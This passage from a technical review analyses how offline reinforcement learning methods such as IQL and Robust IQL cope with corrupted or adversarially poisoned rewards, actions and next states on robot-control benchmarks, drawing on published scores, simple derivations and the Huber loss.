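Li and colleagues attribute this to two conditions that must both hold. A pessimistic method assigns low values to anything outside the data, so its agent tries to stay in states the data covers over the long run, a tendency they call a survival instinct. The dataset must also be biased so that staying in those states means behaving well. For example, a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly good ones.

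In one example, an agent in a small grid must reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic method treats a recording that stops early as the worst outcome, so it learns to reach the key whichever of three false rewards it receives. Behavior cloning fails on the same data because it also copies the recordings that end in the lava.

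Their theorem generalizes the example. A sufficiently pessimistic method behaves as if it were maximizing the recorded reward while staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the recorded reward hardly matters. The proofs cover several pessimistic methods, including ATAC, but not IQL, which Li and colleagues describe as lacking explicit pessimism.

They tested IQL on the same medium-replay datasets that Yang and colleagues later corrupted:

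| Rewards used to train IQL | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 43.7 | 61.0 | 57.7 |
| All zero | 36.1 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 35.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| True × −1 | 18.1 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| True, with falls removed | – | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| None (behavior cloning) | 35.9 | 26.7 | 19.3 |

The low Hopper and Walker2d scores with wrong rewards cannot be attributed to the rewards. For those runs, Li and colleagues also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls, because their theory requires data that contain only safe states. After this deletion, IQL scored only 6.1 and 0.7 even with the true rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable when nothing marks the end of an episode.

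HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so its scores do not have this problem, and they match the derivation above. When all rewards are zero, the correct Q and V are also zero, every action has a weight of 1, and IQL should reduce to behavior cloning. IQL scored 36.1 and behavior cloning 35.9. Random rewards, which carry no information, gave nearly the same result. Negating the rewards (k = −1) makes the policy prefer the worse actions, and IQL scored well below behavior cloning.

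The survival instinct is therefore a poor explanation for IQL's scores in the 2023 corruption test. Li and colleagues found that the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d have a weaker link between length and quality than most of the others, and that HalfCheetah has none. If the rewards in the corruption test had not affected what IQL learned, it should have scored close to behavior cloning, but on Walker2d and Hopper it scored more than three times as high. It must have been learning from the 70% of rewards that were uncorrupted.

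The explanation is more plausible for datasets with a stronger bias. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, IQL scored 94.5 with negated rewards, compared with 53.6 for behavior cloning. On Meta-World, another benchmark, which uses robot-arm tasks, IQL opened a door in 94% of attempts with true rewards and 92% with negated ones. But negating the rewards cut its success rate at inserting a peg from 60% to 11%.

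All of these scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues chose β and τ separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, based on how well the trained policies scored on the real task. Someone who had only the false rewards could not do this. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train new methods on wrong rewards to find out how much of a benchmark score comes from the rewards.

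### Poisoning that targets good actions

Yang and colleagues' adversarial reward attack is fairly mild for an adversarial attack. It flips the signs of randomly chosen rewards, which shrinks the expected rewards of good and bad actions toward zero by the same factor. An attacker who changes rewards according to the state and action can instead reverse the ranking of actions.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed such an attack. The attacker needs the whole dataset but does not need to know which method the victim will use. It has three steps:

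1. Train an agent on the dataset with all rewards negated, which yields one of the worst policies the data support.
2. Train a series of good policies (five in the main experiments).
3. Raise the reward of each recorded action that is close to what the bad policy would do, and give a low reward to actions close to what any of the good policies would do.

Li and colleagues described how an offline agent tends to follow some policy that the data support. The attack relies on this tendency, making bad policies look like the best of those the data support.

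Xu and colleagues tested IQL on two medium-replay datasets. They capped the total change in rewards at the amount needed to flip 30% of the signs at random.

| Rewards used to train IQL | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.3 | 80.2 |
| 30% of signs flipped at random | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Targeted attack, same budget | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| All signs flipped | 1.1 | −0.2 |

Random flipping is the same corruption as the adversarial attack at ε = 1, and it also barely affected IQL's scores on these tasks. The targeted attack, with the same budget, lowered IQL's score on Walker2d by 48 points. Averaging doesn't protect against the targeted attack, because similar actions in similar states all receive similar false rewards. The critic can fit these false rewards perfectly and still rank the actions wrongly.

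Xu and colleagues also adapted an older attack from online learning, which promotes an arbitrary policy whether or not the data support it. On HalfCheetah, this attack did more damage than the targeted one, reducing IQL's score to 1.7 compared with 37.8. On Walker2d, IQL still scored 60.2. IQL's score under one attack therefore doesn't guarantee a similar score under a different attack of the same size.

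When Xu and colleagues halved the largest change allowed to any single reward but kept the total the same, the attack became slightly more effective on the two datasets they tried, probably because it could reach more transitions. A limit on how far any one reward may deviate would therefore not have stopped it. The more recent *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also focuses on how to spread the changes, and replaces fixed limits on individual changes with one budget for the whole dataset.

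Xu and colleagues separately compared four other methods under their attack, using Hopper's medium-expert data. AWAC, which shares IQL's weighted copying but not its in-sample critic, resisted the attack best.

### The error that no method can remove

Some damage from false rewards is unavoidable, however good the algorithm. Suppose an adversary can replace 4% of the rewards. In one environment, an action always gives a reward of 0, and the adversary replaces 4% of the zeros with 5. In another, the action gives a reward of 5 in 4% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the adversary changes nothing. The two datasets look identical, but the action is worth 0 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. No algorithm can determine which environment produced the data, even with more of it.

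The example also shows that the unavoidable error is of order √c, where c is the corruption rate. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of about σ, a rare reward that occurs with probability c can be as large as σ/√c and so add σ√c to the mean. If rewards cannot exceed a known limit R, such a reward can add at most cR, which shrinks faster as c falls.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives an algorithm whose error reaches this √c limit when only the rewards are corrupted. Before updating a Q-value, the algorithm collects many rewards for that state and action. It uses half of them to set an upper and a lower cutoff, clips the other half to those cutoffs, and averages the clipped rewards. The setting is far from IQL's because the algorithm works with a finite table of states and receives a continuing stream of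 new data. The guarantee also requires a corruption rate below about 8%, so it would not cover the 30% rate in Yang and colleagues' test.

IQL has no guarantee of this kind for arbitrary false rewards. Its squared error fits a mean, which a single large enough false reward can move by any amount. The Huber loss in Robust IQL limits that effect. IQL's good results with random rewards come from attacks in which the false rewards average zero and stay within fixed limits, ±30 at ε = 1 and ±60 at ε = 2.

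Someone who knows the possible range of the rewards could also clip them to it before training. If true rewards always lie between −1 and 5, clipping reduces the standard deviation of the random attack's false values from about 17 to about 3. Clipping would not help against an attacker who keeps every false reward within that range.

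## Corrupted actions

IQL uses a corrupted action in two places. The critic takes it as input when learning the value of the pair (s, a), and the policy learns to copy it. The policy therefore learns from corrupted actions directly, whereas a corrupted reward affects it only after the critic has averaged that reward with others.

### What the critic learns from a false action

Corrupting an action leaves the rest of the transition unchanged. The target for Q, r + γV(s'), does not include the recorded action, so a false action does not distort it. However, the critic attaches that target to the wrong action. If a robot pushed hard with one leg and gained speed, but the altered record lists a gentle push, the critic learns that gentle pushes increase speed. This explanation and the one below of the policy's weights are inferences from the loss functions.

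Such records shrink the differences between the estimated values of actions. Suppose two equally common actions in a state are worth 10 and 0, and a fault swaps the labels on 30% of the records of each. The critic then values them at 7 and 3. The better action still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 10 to 4, and V at τ = 0.7 falls from 7 to 5.8. Earlier transitions use this lower V in their targets, so some error propagates backward. The error stays moderate because an average of true outcomes cannot lie outside their range, whereas a false reward or next state can push the estimate beyond it.

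### The policy learns a weighted mean

The IQL policy that Yang and colleagues tested outputs a single action for each state. For a policy of this kind, advantage-weighted regression amounts to minimizing a weighted squared error:

E[exp(β(Q̂(s, a) − V(s))) ‖a − π(s)‖²]

Take a group of records from nearly the same state, and write wᵢ for the exponential weight of record i. Setting the derivative to zero gives

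π(s) = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The policy therefore learns the weighted mean of the recorded actions. The Gaussian policy in IQL's official code is also centered on this mean if the network is flexible enough to fit it.

Suppose the true action is always 0.4 and all weights are equal. If an attacker shifts 30% of the labels by −0.5, those labels become −0.1, and the policy learns

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.25

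If the altered labels instead move up by 0.5 half the time and down by 0.5 the other half, the mean is still 0.4.

Random corruption is symmetric in this way because its uniform noise is as likely to raise a coordinate of the action as to lower it. At a corruption rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1, the error in the mean of n equally weighted records is typically about 0.32/√n standard deviations of that coordinate across the dataset. With 100 similar records, this is only 0.03. Unequal weights make the error somewhat larger because fewer records then dominate the mean.

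Adversarial corruption searches for a nearby action with a low estimated value, and in similar states it tends to push the action in the same direction. If it moves a coordinate of each corrupted action by a full standard deviation, the learned action moves by 0.3 standard deviations, and collecting more data does not reduce this shift.

Behavior cloning can test this reasoning because it has no critic, so corrupted actions affect only its labels. On the medium-replay datasets with clean actions, it scored 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper. With random action noise, the scores were 36.2, 18.1 and 22.8. Adversarial changes of the same maximum size reduced them to 14.0, 5.4 and 15.5.

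### Why the weights do not filter out false actions

Advantage weighting is meant to play down bad actions, but it does not reliably protect IQL from the ones an attacker inserts. Each weight depends on the value that the critic has learned for the recorded state-action pair, and the altered record still has the reward and next state that the true action produced. If the true action was excellent, the critic gives the false one a high value too, and the policy copies it strongly.

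In the example above, all the records have the same outcome, whether or not their labels are false. Their targets and weights are therefore equal, and the policy still learns 0.25. A larger β does not change this, and neither does adding records of worse actions, although those records get lower weights. If the attack picks records at random, about 30% of the good records have false labels, so the weighted mean shifts by the same proportion.

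The critic can correct for a false action only if the dataset also contains uncorrupted records of similar actions. Suppose some robots actually took the action −0.1 in that state and fell over. The network then averages their low returns with the false record's high one, which lowers the false record's weight. Medium-replay data probably offers some protection of this kind because it includes poor behavior from early in training, but it is hard to tell how much from the published scores.

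### Scores with random and adversarial actions

These are the medium-replay scores at a scale of 1, with 30% of the actions altered. Robust IQL is the modified version of IQL that Yang and colleagues proposed.

| Method | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, random | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, adversarial | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 42.2 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 37.9 |
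| Robust IQL | 42.9 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 31.7 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| SQL | 42.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| CQL | 19.9 | 62.7 | 69.8 | −2.3 | 27.0 | 32.2 |
| EDAC | 47.4 | 83.2 | 100.8 | 32.7 | 41.9 | 25.7 |
| MSG | 52.0 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 23.0 |
| Behavior cloning | 36.2 | 18.1 | 22.8 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 15.5 |

Random action noise lowers IQL's scores only slightly. For comparison, *Drift Q-Learning* lists clean-data scores for IQL of 45 on HalfCheetah, 73 on Walker2d and 95 on Hopper. The apparent drop on Hopper may not be real, since Li and colleagues measured only 61.0 on that task with clean data.

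The same holds in D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, where Yang and colleagues altered 20% of the actions at random. IQL scored 63.5 and 65.6 on the two medium mazes and 33.1 and 33.7 on the two large ones. *Drift Q-Learning* reports clean-data scores of 66, 74, 42 and 30 for IQL. Robust IQL scored 64.6, 62.3, 33.2 and 30.9 on the corrupted data, no better than IQL, probably because IQL had lost so little.

Adversarial changes to actions hurt IQL much more than random changes do, lowering its average score over the three locomotion tasks from 63.3 to 31.0. Robust IQL recovers much of the loss on Walker2d and Hopper, with settings tuned for each task and attack. It uses an ensemble of Q-functions and gives less weight to records on which they disagree. The ensemble helps more against corrupted actions and observations than against corrupted rewards and next states.

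Decision Transformer did well in the rest of the corruption test but poorly with corrupted actions. With random changes to the actions, it scored 36.3, 10.3 and 15.5, no better than behavior cloning on Walker2d and Hopper. Unlike IQL's policy, it takes earlier actions as input, so one corrupted action can affect its predictions at several later steps. Yang and colleagues do not test whether this explains the low scores.

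### EDAC does well despite evaluating unseen actions

IQL's critic avoids evaluating unseen actions, but an algorithm doesn't need to do this to tolerate false ones. EDAC's critic evaluates unseen actions, and EDAC still beat IQL on all three tasks with random action noise, by 24.5 points on Hopper. MSG also evaluates them, and it had the best HalfCheetah score in the table for both kinds of corruption. These results are evidence against the explanation that IQL tolerates false actions because its critic avoids unseen ones.

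A simpler explanation for both IQL and EDAC is that their targets do not include the recorded action, so a false action leaves the targets intact. EDAC's target combines the recorded reward with its critic's value for the recorded next state and a newly proposed action. This would also explain why EDAC does well on Hopper when actions are randomly corrupted but collapses there under the other three kinds of random corruption. Random noise may also help EDAC by giving its critic training data for a wider range of actions, though the values it learns for them are only approximately right. Both explanations are inferences, and neither requires the critic to stay within the dataset.

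EDAC loses its lead on the medium-expert datasets, however. With random action noise, IQL scored 88.6 on HalfCheetah, 112.7 on Walker2d and 77.8 on Hopper, while EDAC scored 45.4, 48.4 and 23.5. Expert data covers a narrower range of actions, so a policy trained to maximize estimated value may more readily choose actions outside the data. But EDAC did not exceed 52 in any of the twelve medium-expert settings, whichever part of the transition was corrupted, so its low scores may have little to do with corrupted actions in particular.

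### Doubling the size of the changes

Yang and colleagues also doubled the corruption scale on Walker2d and Hopper:

| Method | Walker2d, random | Hopper, random | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 69.9 | 75.1 | 3.0 | 21.8 |
| Robust IQL | 82.9 | 92.7 | 7.9 | 23.8 |
| SQL | 79.0 | 38.8 | 5.6 | 19.3 |
| CQL | 15.4 | 19.2 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| EDAC | 77.5 | 31.9 | 9.2 | 23.3 |
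| MSG | 16.3 | 35.9 | 4.8 | 22.8 |
| Behavior cloning | 13.3 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

IQL lost less than two points on each task when the random noise doubled, as expected if the noise mostly cancels. EDAC held up on Walker2d but fell from 100.8 to 31.9 on Hopper. IQL's in-sample critic alone doesn't explain the difference, because SQL also has one and fell from 73.4 to 38.8 on Hopper.

Every method in the table performs poorly when the adversarial changes are doubled. IQL nearly fails on Walker2d and its score stays low on Hopper, and Robust IQL does hardly better. Robust IQL scores 7.9 on Walker2d, compared with 66.0 to 81.1 on the same task under the other three kinds of adversarial corruption at this scale, so its changes to IQL work for those kinds but don't solve the problem of corrupted actions.

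The weighted mean may explain this. At a scale of 2, a consistent attack can move the learned action by up to 0.6 standard deviations in every coordinate. Robust IQL makes the critic's loss less sensitive to outliers but still trains the policy with a weighted squared error, so the policy still learns a mean. An absolute error would fit the median, which is still 0.4 in the earlier example because 70% of the labels are correct. That advantage shrinks when the uncorrupted actions in a state are widely spread, as they often are in replay data. Yang and colleagues did not try an absolute error for the policy.

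### Noisy actions that the robot really took

More recent papers test noisy actions on robot tasks from the benchmark *OGBench*, but there the noise is part of the behavior that produced the data. If a robot takes a noisy version of its intended action, and the dataset stores that version with its actual result, the record is accurate.

The difference matters a great deal for IQL. In the earlier example, the good action is 0.4 and 30% of the records list −0.1. If the robot really took the action −0.1 and the result was worse by 1, then at β = 3 each good record has about 20 times the weight of a bad one, and the policy learns 0.39. If the records are false, it learns 0.25. Advantage weighting works as intended when bad actions are recorded accurately. This is how IQL learned a good route in the original paper's small maze, where one trajectory was optimal and the other 99 were random.

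Noise in the robot's actual behavior can even be essential. *OGBench* varied the amount of Gaussian noise in an expert's actions during data collection. In the basic task of picking up and placing a cube, success fell from 99% to 6% when the expert's actions had no noise. A flawless expert visits few states, so the dataset does not show how to recover from a mistake. Falsified action records do not have this benefit because the robot never visited any additional states.

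*Drift Q-Learning* calls its test "random-action corruption," but the random actions come from the rule for collecting data, so the test is closer to recording clumsy behavior than to damaging the records afterward. The paper's method, DriftQL, did best at every noise level on a cube task. In a large ant maze, another method, ReBRAC, was ahead at the lower noise levels, and DriftQL overtook it at the highest, where 40% of the actions were random. DriftQL and ReBRAC are the only methods named in the paper's discussion of the test, and neither uses IQL's critic. Without the added noise, IQL succeeded in 85% of attempts at the cube task and 48% at the maze, compared with 93% and 95% for DriftQL.

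Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, used the benchmark's ready-made "noisy" datasets, which expert policies produced with larger, uncorrelated Gaussian noise in their actions. The robot actually took these noisy actions, so the records were again accurate. Their method, QAM, trains a policy that can represent several separate good actions, and uses the critic's gradient to steer it toward better ones. On a task with three cubes to move, they report that one variant of QAM lost only a little performance on the noisy data, while every other method they tried, except a close relative of QAM, failed completely.

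This is a smaller achievement than it may seem, because no method in their main offline comparison succeeded in more than 8% of attempts even on the standard three-cube data, so noise could not lower performance by much. That comparison includes IFQL, a descendant of IQL that trains its critic with IQL's losses, samples several actions from a model of the dataset's behavior and takes the one with the highest Q-value. IFQL already scored 0 on the standard three-cube data, so a failure on the noisy version would not be evidence of how IQL's critic copes with noise.

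## Corrupted next states and the Huber loss

Corrupted next states and corrupted rewards both enter IQL only through the target for Q, but IQL performs much worse with corrupted next states. The table gives medium-replay scores with 30% of the next states altered at a scale of 1, along with the spread over four seeds for IQL and Robust IQL.

| Method | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, random | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, adversarial | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, adversarial |
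|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 36.7 ± 1.8 | 17.7 ± 7.3 | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 26.7 ± 0.7 | −0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.3 ± 1.1 |
| Robust IQL | 43.1 ± 0.2 | 78.2 ± 1.8 | 51.5 ± 8.1 | 35.8 ± 2.1 | 60.6 ± 21.8 | 65.7 ± 21.1 |
| SQL | 35.5 | 15.3 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 18.9 |
| CQL | 29.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| EDAC | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 33.7 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 35.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
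| Behavior cloning | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

Behavior cloning does not use next states, so corrupting them does not change its scores. With random corruption, IQL does about as well as behavior cloning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so its critic barely helps. IQL does worse than behavior cloning on Hopper and in all three adversarial settings, so the critic lowers performance in those cases.

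The collapse recurred when *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* repeated the random test with five seeds instead of four. IQL scored 37.1 on HalfCheetah, 14.9 on Walker2d and 0.8 on Hopper.

### Values at unseen states

Because the test corrupts s' independently of s, the target for Q can use V at a state on which V was never trained. Hopper's state has 11 coordinates, and uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in each moves a next state by about 1.9 standard deviations. The coordinates of a moving body depend on one another, so adding independent noise produces many next states that combine postures and velocities never found together in the data. V has to extrapolate to these states, since IQL avoids only unseen actions. This explanation is an inference from the losses; Yang and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the shape of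 the target distribution.

Even where V is accurate, noise that averages zero in the state does not have to average zero in the value. Suppose V depends only on how far the robot leans:

V = 300 − 60x²

Here x is the robot's lean in standard deviations, and an upright robot (x = 0) has a value V of 300. If noise spreads x evenly between −1 and 1, x still averages zero, but x² averages 1/3, so V averages 280. The noise lowers the average value because any lean is worse than none.

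The adversarial version corrupts s' to minimize the value that a separately trained EDAC agent gives to its own action in that state. That estimate is close to V(s'), the value IQL bootstraps from, so the attack aims directly at IQL's target even though it uses another method's critic.

### How bootstrapping multiplies the error

Let b be the average error that corruption adds to V at a corrupted next state. With 30% of next states corrupted, each target picks up an extra error of 0.3γb on average, plus γ times whatever error V already has. If b is the same everywhere and episodes never end, the error e in the learned values settles where

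e = γ(e + 0.3b)

which gives e = 0.3γb/(1 − γ), or 29.7b at γ = 0.99. The shortfall of 20 in the example grows to 594, and a state truly worth 300 ends up with a learned value of −294.

The error does harm because it varies from state to state. An equal error in every state would cancel out of the advantage Q − V. The error is largest where V changes most sharply, and for a hopping robot those may well be the fast, precarious states that good actions lead to. The critic can then rank a cautious action above a better one. Random reward corruption does not do this on average, because it shrinks all expected rewards by the same factor.

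The error may also grow without limit. Suppose V is larger in magnitude at corrupted next states than at the true ones by a fraction k, as can happen when a network extrapolates. Each round of bootstrapping then multiplies the values by about γ(1 + 0.3k), which is above 1 once k exceeds about 3.4%. A false reward cannot cause this, because it is a fixed number in the dataset and doesn't grow with the critic's estimates.

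These calculations are simplified inferences, but they fit the published observations. Yang and colleagues found that IQL's values on Hopper diverged downward under this corruption, which they attribute to IQL using the smaller of two Q-estimates. They also saw several methods' scores fall during training, and suggest that bootstrapping accumulates errors along the trajectory.

HalfCheetah probably suffers less because falling doesn't end its episodes. In Hopper and Walker2d, a small change in posture can separate a state with hundreds of steps of reward ahead from one about to end the episode, so V has to change steeply between them.

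### Milder damage on expert data

The collapse also depends on the dataset. On the medium-expert datasets, with the same random corruption of next states, IQL kept most of its performance:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 80.4 ± 2.0 | 100.3 ± 7.5 | 69.7 ± 25.3 |
| Robust IQL | 92.2 ± 0.9 | 112.8 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 15.4 |
| SQL | 78.3 | 93.5 | 75.8 |
| Behavior cloning | 59.9 | 97.9 | 52.4 |

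Part of the reason is that copying the actions in expert data already works well. If a damaged critic gives all actions similar weights, IQL becomes roughly behavior cloning, which scores 97.9 on Walker2d with expert data but only 16.0 with replay data. IQL's score of 100.3 on Walker2d with expert data is therefore little evidence that its critic still works despite the corruption.

On HalfCheetah the critic clearly remained useful, since IQL beat behavior cloning by 20 points. The medium-expert datasets are several times larger than the replay datasets, so the critic can average over a larger number of similar transitions. They also contain less of the poor behavior from early training, so noise in the next states may cross fewer steep drops in V. No published experiment separates these explanations, and Yang and colleagues tested only random corruption on these datasets.

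### Heavy-tailed targets

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the distribution of the targets r + γV(s'). They trained IQL for three million steps, then plotted the targets of 2,048 sampled transitions. On Hopper, corrupted next states made the distribution heavy-tailed, with many more targets very far from the average. Corrupted rewards did not have this effect.

They measured this with kurtosis:

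kurtosis = average of (X − mean)⁴ / (variance)²

Kurtosis is very sensitive to extreme values because it raises each target's distance from the mean to the fourth power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 targets lie 10 above the mean and 50 lie 10 below it, the kurtosis is 1. Moving one target on each side to a distance of 100 from the mean raises the kurtosis to about 22.6.

On both Hopper and Walker2d, corrupting the next states raised the kurtosis of the targets far above its level with clean data or corrupted rewards, and higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns. Squared error works badly on such targets because one extreme target can outweigh many ordinary ones.

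The correlation comes from only two tasks and a few versions of each dataset, so it cannot show that the heavy tails cause the collapse. The targets also contain V, and they were measured after training, when V may already have been inaccurate. The heavy tails could therefore result from the critic's failure as well as contribute to it, since Q and V train on each other's estimates.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* later found heavy tails in the policy as well. Every kind of random corruption raised the kurtosis of IQL's action distribution on Hopper, and corrupted rewards raised it most. But IQL still scores well on Hopper with corrupted rewards, so a heavy-tailed policy does not predict a low offline score. The paper attributes this to offline tests using only the policy's most likely action, which the tails hardly affect.

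### Limiting the pull of extreme targets

Robust IQL replaces the squared error for Q with the Huber loss, a standard tool in robust statistics. For an error x = r + γV(s') − Q(s, a), Yang and colleagues define it as

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ

|x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The Huber loss is quadratic when the error x is smaller in magnitude than the threshold δ and linear when it is larger. Its gradient, which determines how much a transition changes Q, is x/δ inside the threshold and has a constant magnitude of 1 outside it. The gradient of the squared error is 2x, which is unbounded.

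| Loss | Gradient at an error of 1 | Gradient at an error of 50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Huber, δ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Huber, δ = 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

With the squared error, a target that is off by 50 contributes as much to the gradient as 50 targets that are off by 1. With the Huber loss at δ = 1, a target that is off by 50, or even 5,000, contributes only as much as one that is off by 1.

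The effect on the learned value is easiest to see with a group of similar transitions. Suppose 70 of them have a correct target of 200, and corruption lowers the other 30 targets to 150. The squared error gives the mean, 185. With the Huber loss at δ = 1, the pulls balance where

70 × (200 − Q) = 30 × 1

so Q is about 199.6. If the false targets fell to −300 instead, the squared error would give 50, while the Huber loss would still give 199.6.

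Bootstrapping amplifies this difference. As before, at γ = 0.99, an average shortfall of 15 in every target grows to 1,500, while a shortfall of 0.43 grows to 43. The Huber loss also weakens the feedback described above, because Q no longer moves in proportion to how extreme V is at corrupted next states.

This protection works as long as the correct targets are in the majority and lie fairly close together. In environments with real randomness, however, the Huber loss can distort value estimates. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the formula. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 200 nine times in ten and to a fall worth 0 otherwise. The true average is 180, but the Huber loss at δ = 1 gives about 199.9 because it treats the rare fall like a corrupted record. A small δ therefore partly undoes the averaging over random outcomes that IQL's separate loss for Q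 provides. The benchmark scores cannot show this distortion because the simulated robots respond to the same action in the same way every time.

### The convergence result and its assumptions

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. They hold V fixed and assume that each target equals the correct one plus noise:

r + γV(s') = r(s, a) + γE[V(s̃)] + noise

Here s̃ is a next state drawn from the true environment. The noise may have heavy tails, but it must average zero, and the average of |noise|^(1+ν) must be finite for some ν > 0. Under these assumptions, the largest error in the learned Q shrinks with the number of transitions N at least as fast as

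N^(−min(ν/(1+ν), 1/2))

up to a constant. If the noise has a finite variance, then ν = 1, and 100 times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. With heavier tails, at ν = 0.5, the same increase cuts it only to about a fifth.

The result comes from a theorem on linear regression (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017). An ordinary mean has the same typical rate when the variance is finite, but *Adaptive Huber Regression* proves that the Huber loss also makes large errors exponentially rare, even if the data has heavy tails.

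Directed corruption violates the assumption that the noise averages zero. An attacker who searches for low-value next states makes the false targets too low on average. In the example above, the noise has a mean of −15. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Random corruption can also violate the assumption, as the leaning robot shows, because V is nonlinear.

(As printed, the assumption requires the noise to average zero even for a given s'. With r and V fixed, this would leave no noise at all in the case of next-state corruption. The regression theorem needs only a zero average for each state and action.)

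The theorem also sets the threshold differently from Robust IQL, which uses a fixed δ. Sun and colleagues let the threshold grow with the number of observations N, in proportion to √N when the variance is finite, because a fixed threshold gives a biased estimate when the errors are asymmetric. With 10,000 observations and a small allowed probability of failure, their formula puts the threshold at roughly 30 times the standard deviation of the noise, so almost every error falls in the quadratic part of the loss.

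With directed corruption, that bias helps. In the example, a growing threshold would move Q toward the mean of 185, while the fixed threshold keeps it at 199.6. The convergence result therefore does not explain why Robust IQL tolerates adversarial next states. A simpler explanation is that a small fixed threshold makes Q follow the majority of the targets, which are correct. Sun and colleagues distinguish heavy-tailed noise, the problem they study, from the older problem of a dataset in which someone has replaced a share of the records.

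The theorem also requires each state-action pair to make up at least some fixed share of the data, because Yang and colleagues apply it by treating every pair as a separate parameter. But almost every pair in the robot datasets occurs only once. A table that stored a separate value for each pair would copy the pair's single target exactly under either loss, even if that target were false. The Huber loss can help on these tasks only because a neural network has to fit many similar transitions together, and the theorem does not cover that case.

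### A contradiction about δ

In the formula in the paper's main text, the loss behaves like an absolute error when δ is small and like a squared error when δ is large. Sun and colleagues scale the loss differently, but δ has the same effect. Yang and colleagues write the opposite in their appendix: the loss approaches the squared error as δ approaches 0 and the absolute error as δ grows.

The appendix bases this on an experiment with Walker2d and Hopper in which each of the four parts of a transition was corrupted at a rate of 20%. Robust IQL's score was closest to plain IQL's at δ = 0.1, best or nearly best at δ = 1, and slightly lower at δ = 3. If the formula in the main text describes the code, the score should have moved toward IQL's as δ increased. The results therefore fit the appendix better, but they do not prove it right, because training with an absolute error can also converge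 slowly, and that alone might lower the score at δ = 0.1.

The code may use the inverse of the tuned parameter, such as 1/δ, as its threshold. The README that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published with their code gives the default corruption rate and scale but does not mention δ, so it does not confirm this. Anyone reusing the published settings should first check the loss function in the training script.

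The contradiction matters less for next-state corruption than for the other kinds. The first table lists δ = 1 in five of the six next-state settings, so the threshold is 1 whether it equals δ or 1/δ. The exception is HalfCheetah with random corruption, where δ = 3. For randomly corrupted observations, δ is 0.1 on all three tasks. A threshold of δ = 0.1 would make the loss almost a pure absolute error, while a threshold of 1/δ = 10 would make it much closer to a squared error.

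### How much Robust IQL recovers

When next states are randomly corrupted, Robust IQL scores 60 points more than IQL on Walker2d and 50 more on Hopper. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* reran Robust IQL and got similar results, with scores of 42.0 on HalfCheetah, 80.0 on Walker2d and 44.6 on Hopper. This is fairly strong evidence that the improvement is real, although the Hopper score is still well below the 84.8 that Robust IQL gets when rewards are randomly corrupted.

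The adversarial scores are much less certain. The spreads of 21.8 on Walker2d and 21.1 on Hopper come from only four seeds, so it probably means nothing that Robust IQL scored higher on Hopper with adversarial corruption (65.7) than with random corruption (51.5). IQL scored about zero on both tasks, and that gap is too large to be chance. On HalfCheetah, Robust IQL scored 35.8, the same as behavior cloning, so it avoids IQL's drop in performance there but with no visible benefit from its critic.

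Robust IQL also normalizes observations and uses an ensemble of Q-functions, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the Huber loss. But Yang and colleagues found that adding only the Huber loss to IQL made it much more robust to corrupted next states. When they removed one component of Robust IQL at a time on Walker2d and Hopper, the Huber loss mattered more for corrupted rewards and next states, which are used to compute the target for Q, than for corrupted observations and actions.

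When the corruption scale was doubled, Robust IQL's average score across all four kinds of corruption on Walker2d and Hopper was 53.5% higher than IQL's with random corruption and 124.0% higher with adversarial corruption. On Walker2d with adversarial next states, Robust IQL scored no worse than at the original scale. With random corruption at the doubled scale, IQL's average works out to about 27 when observations or next states were corrupted and about 66 when rewards or actions were.

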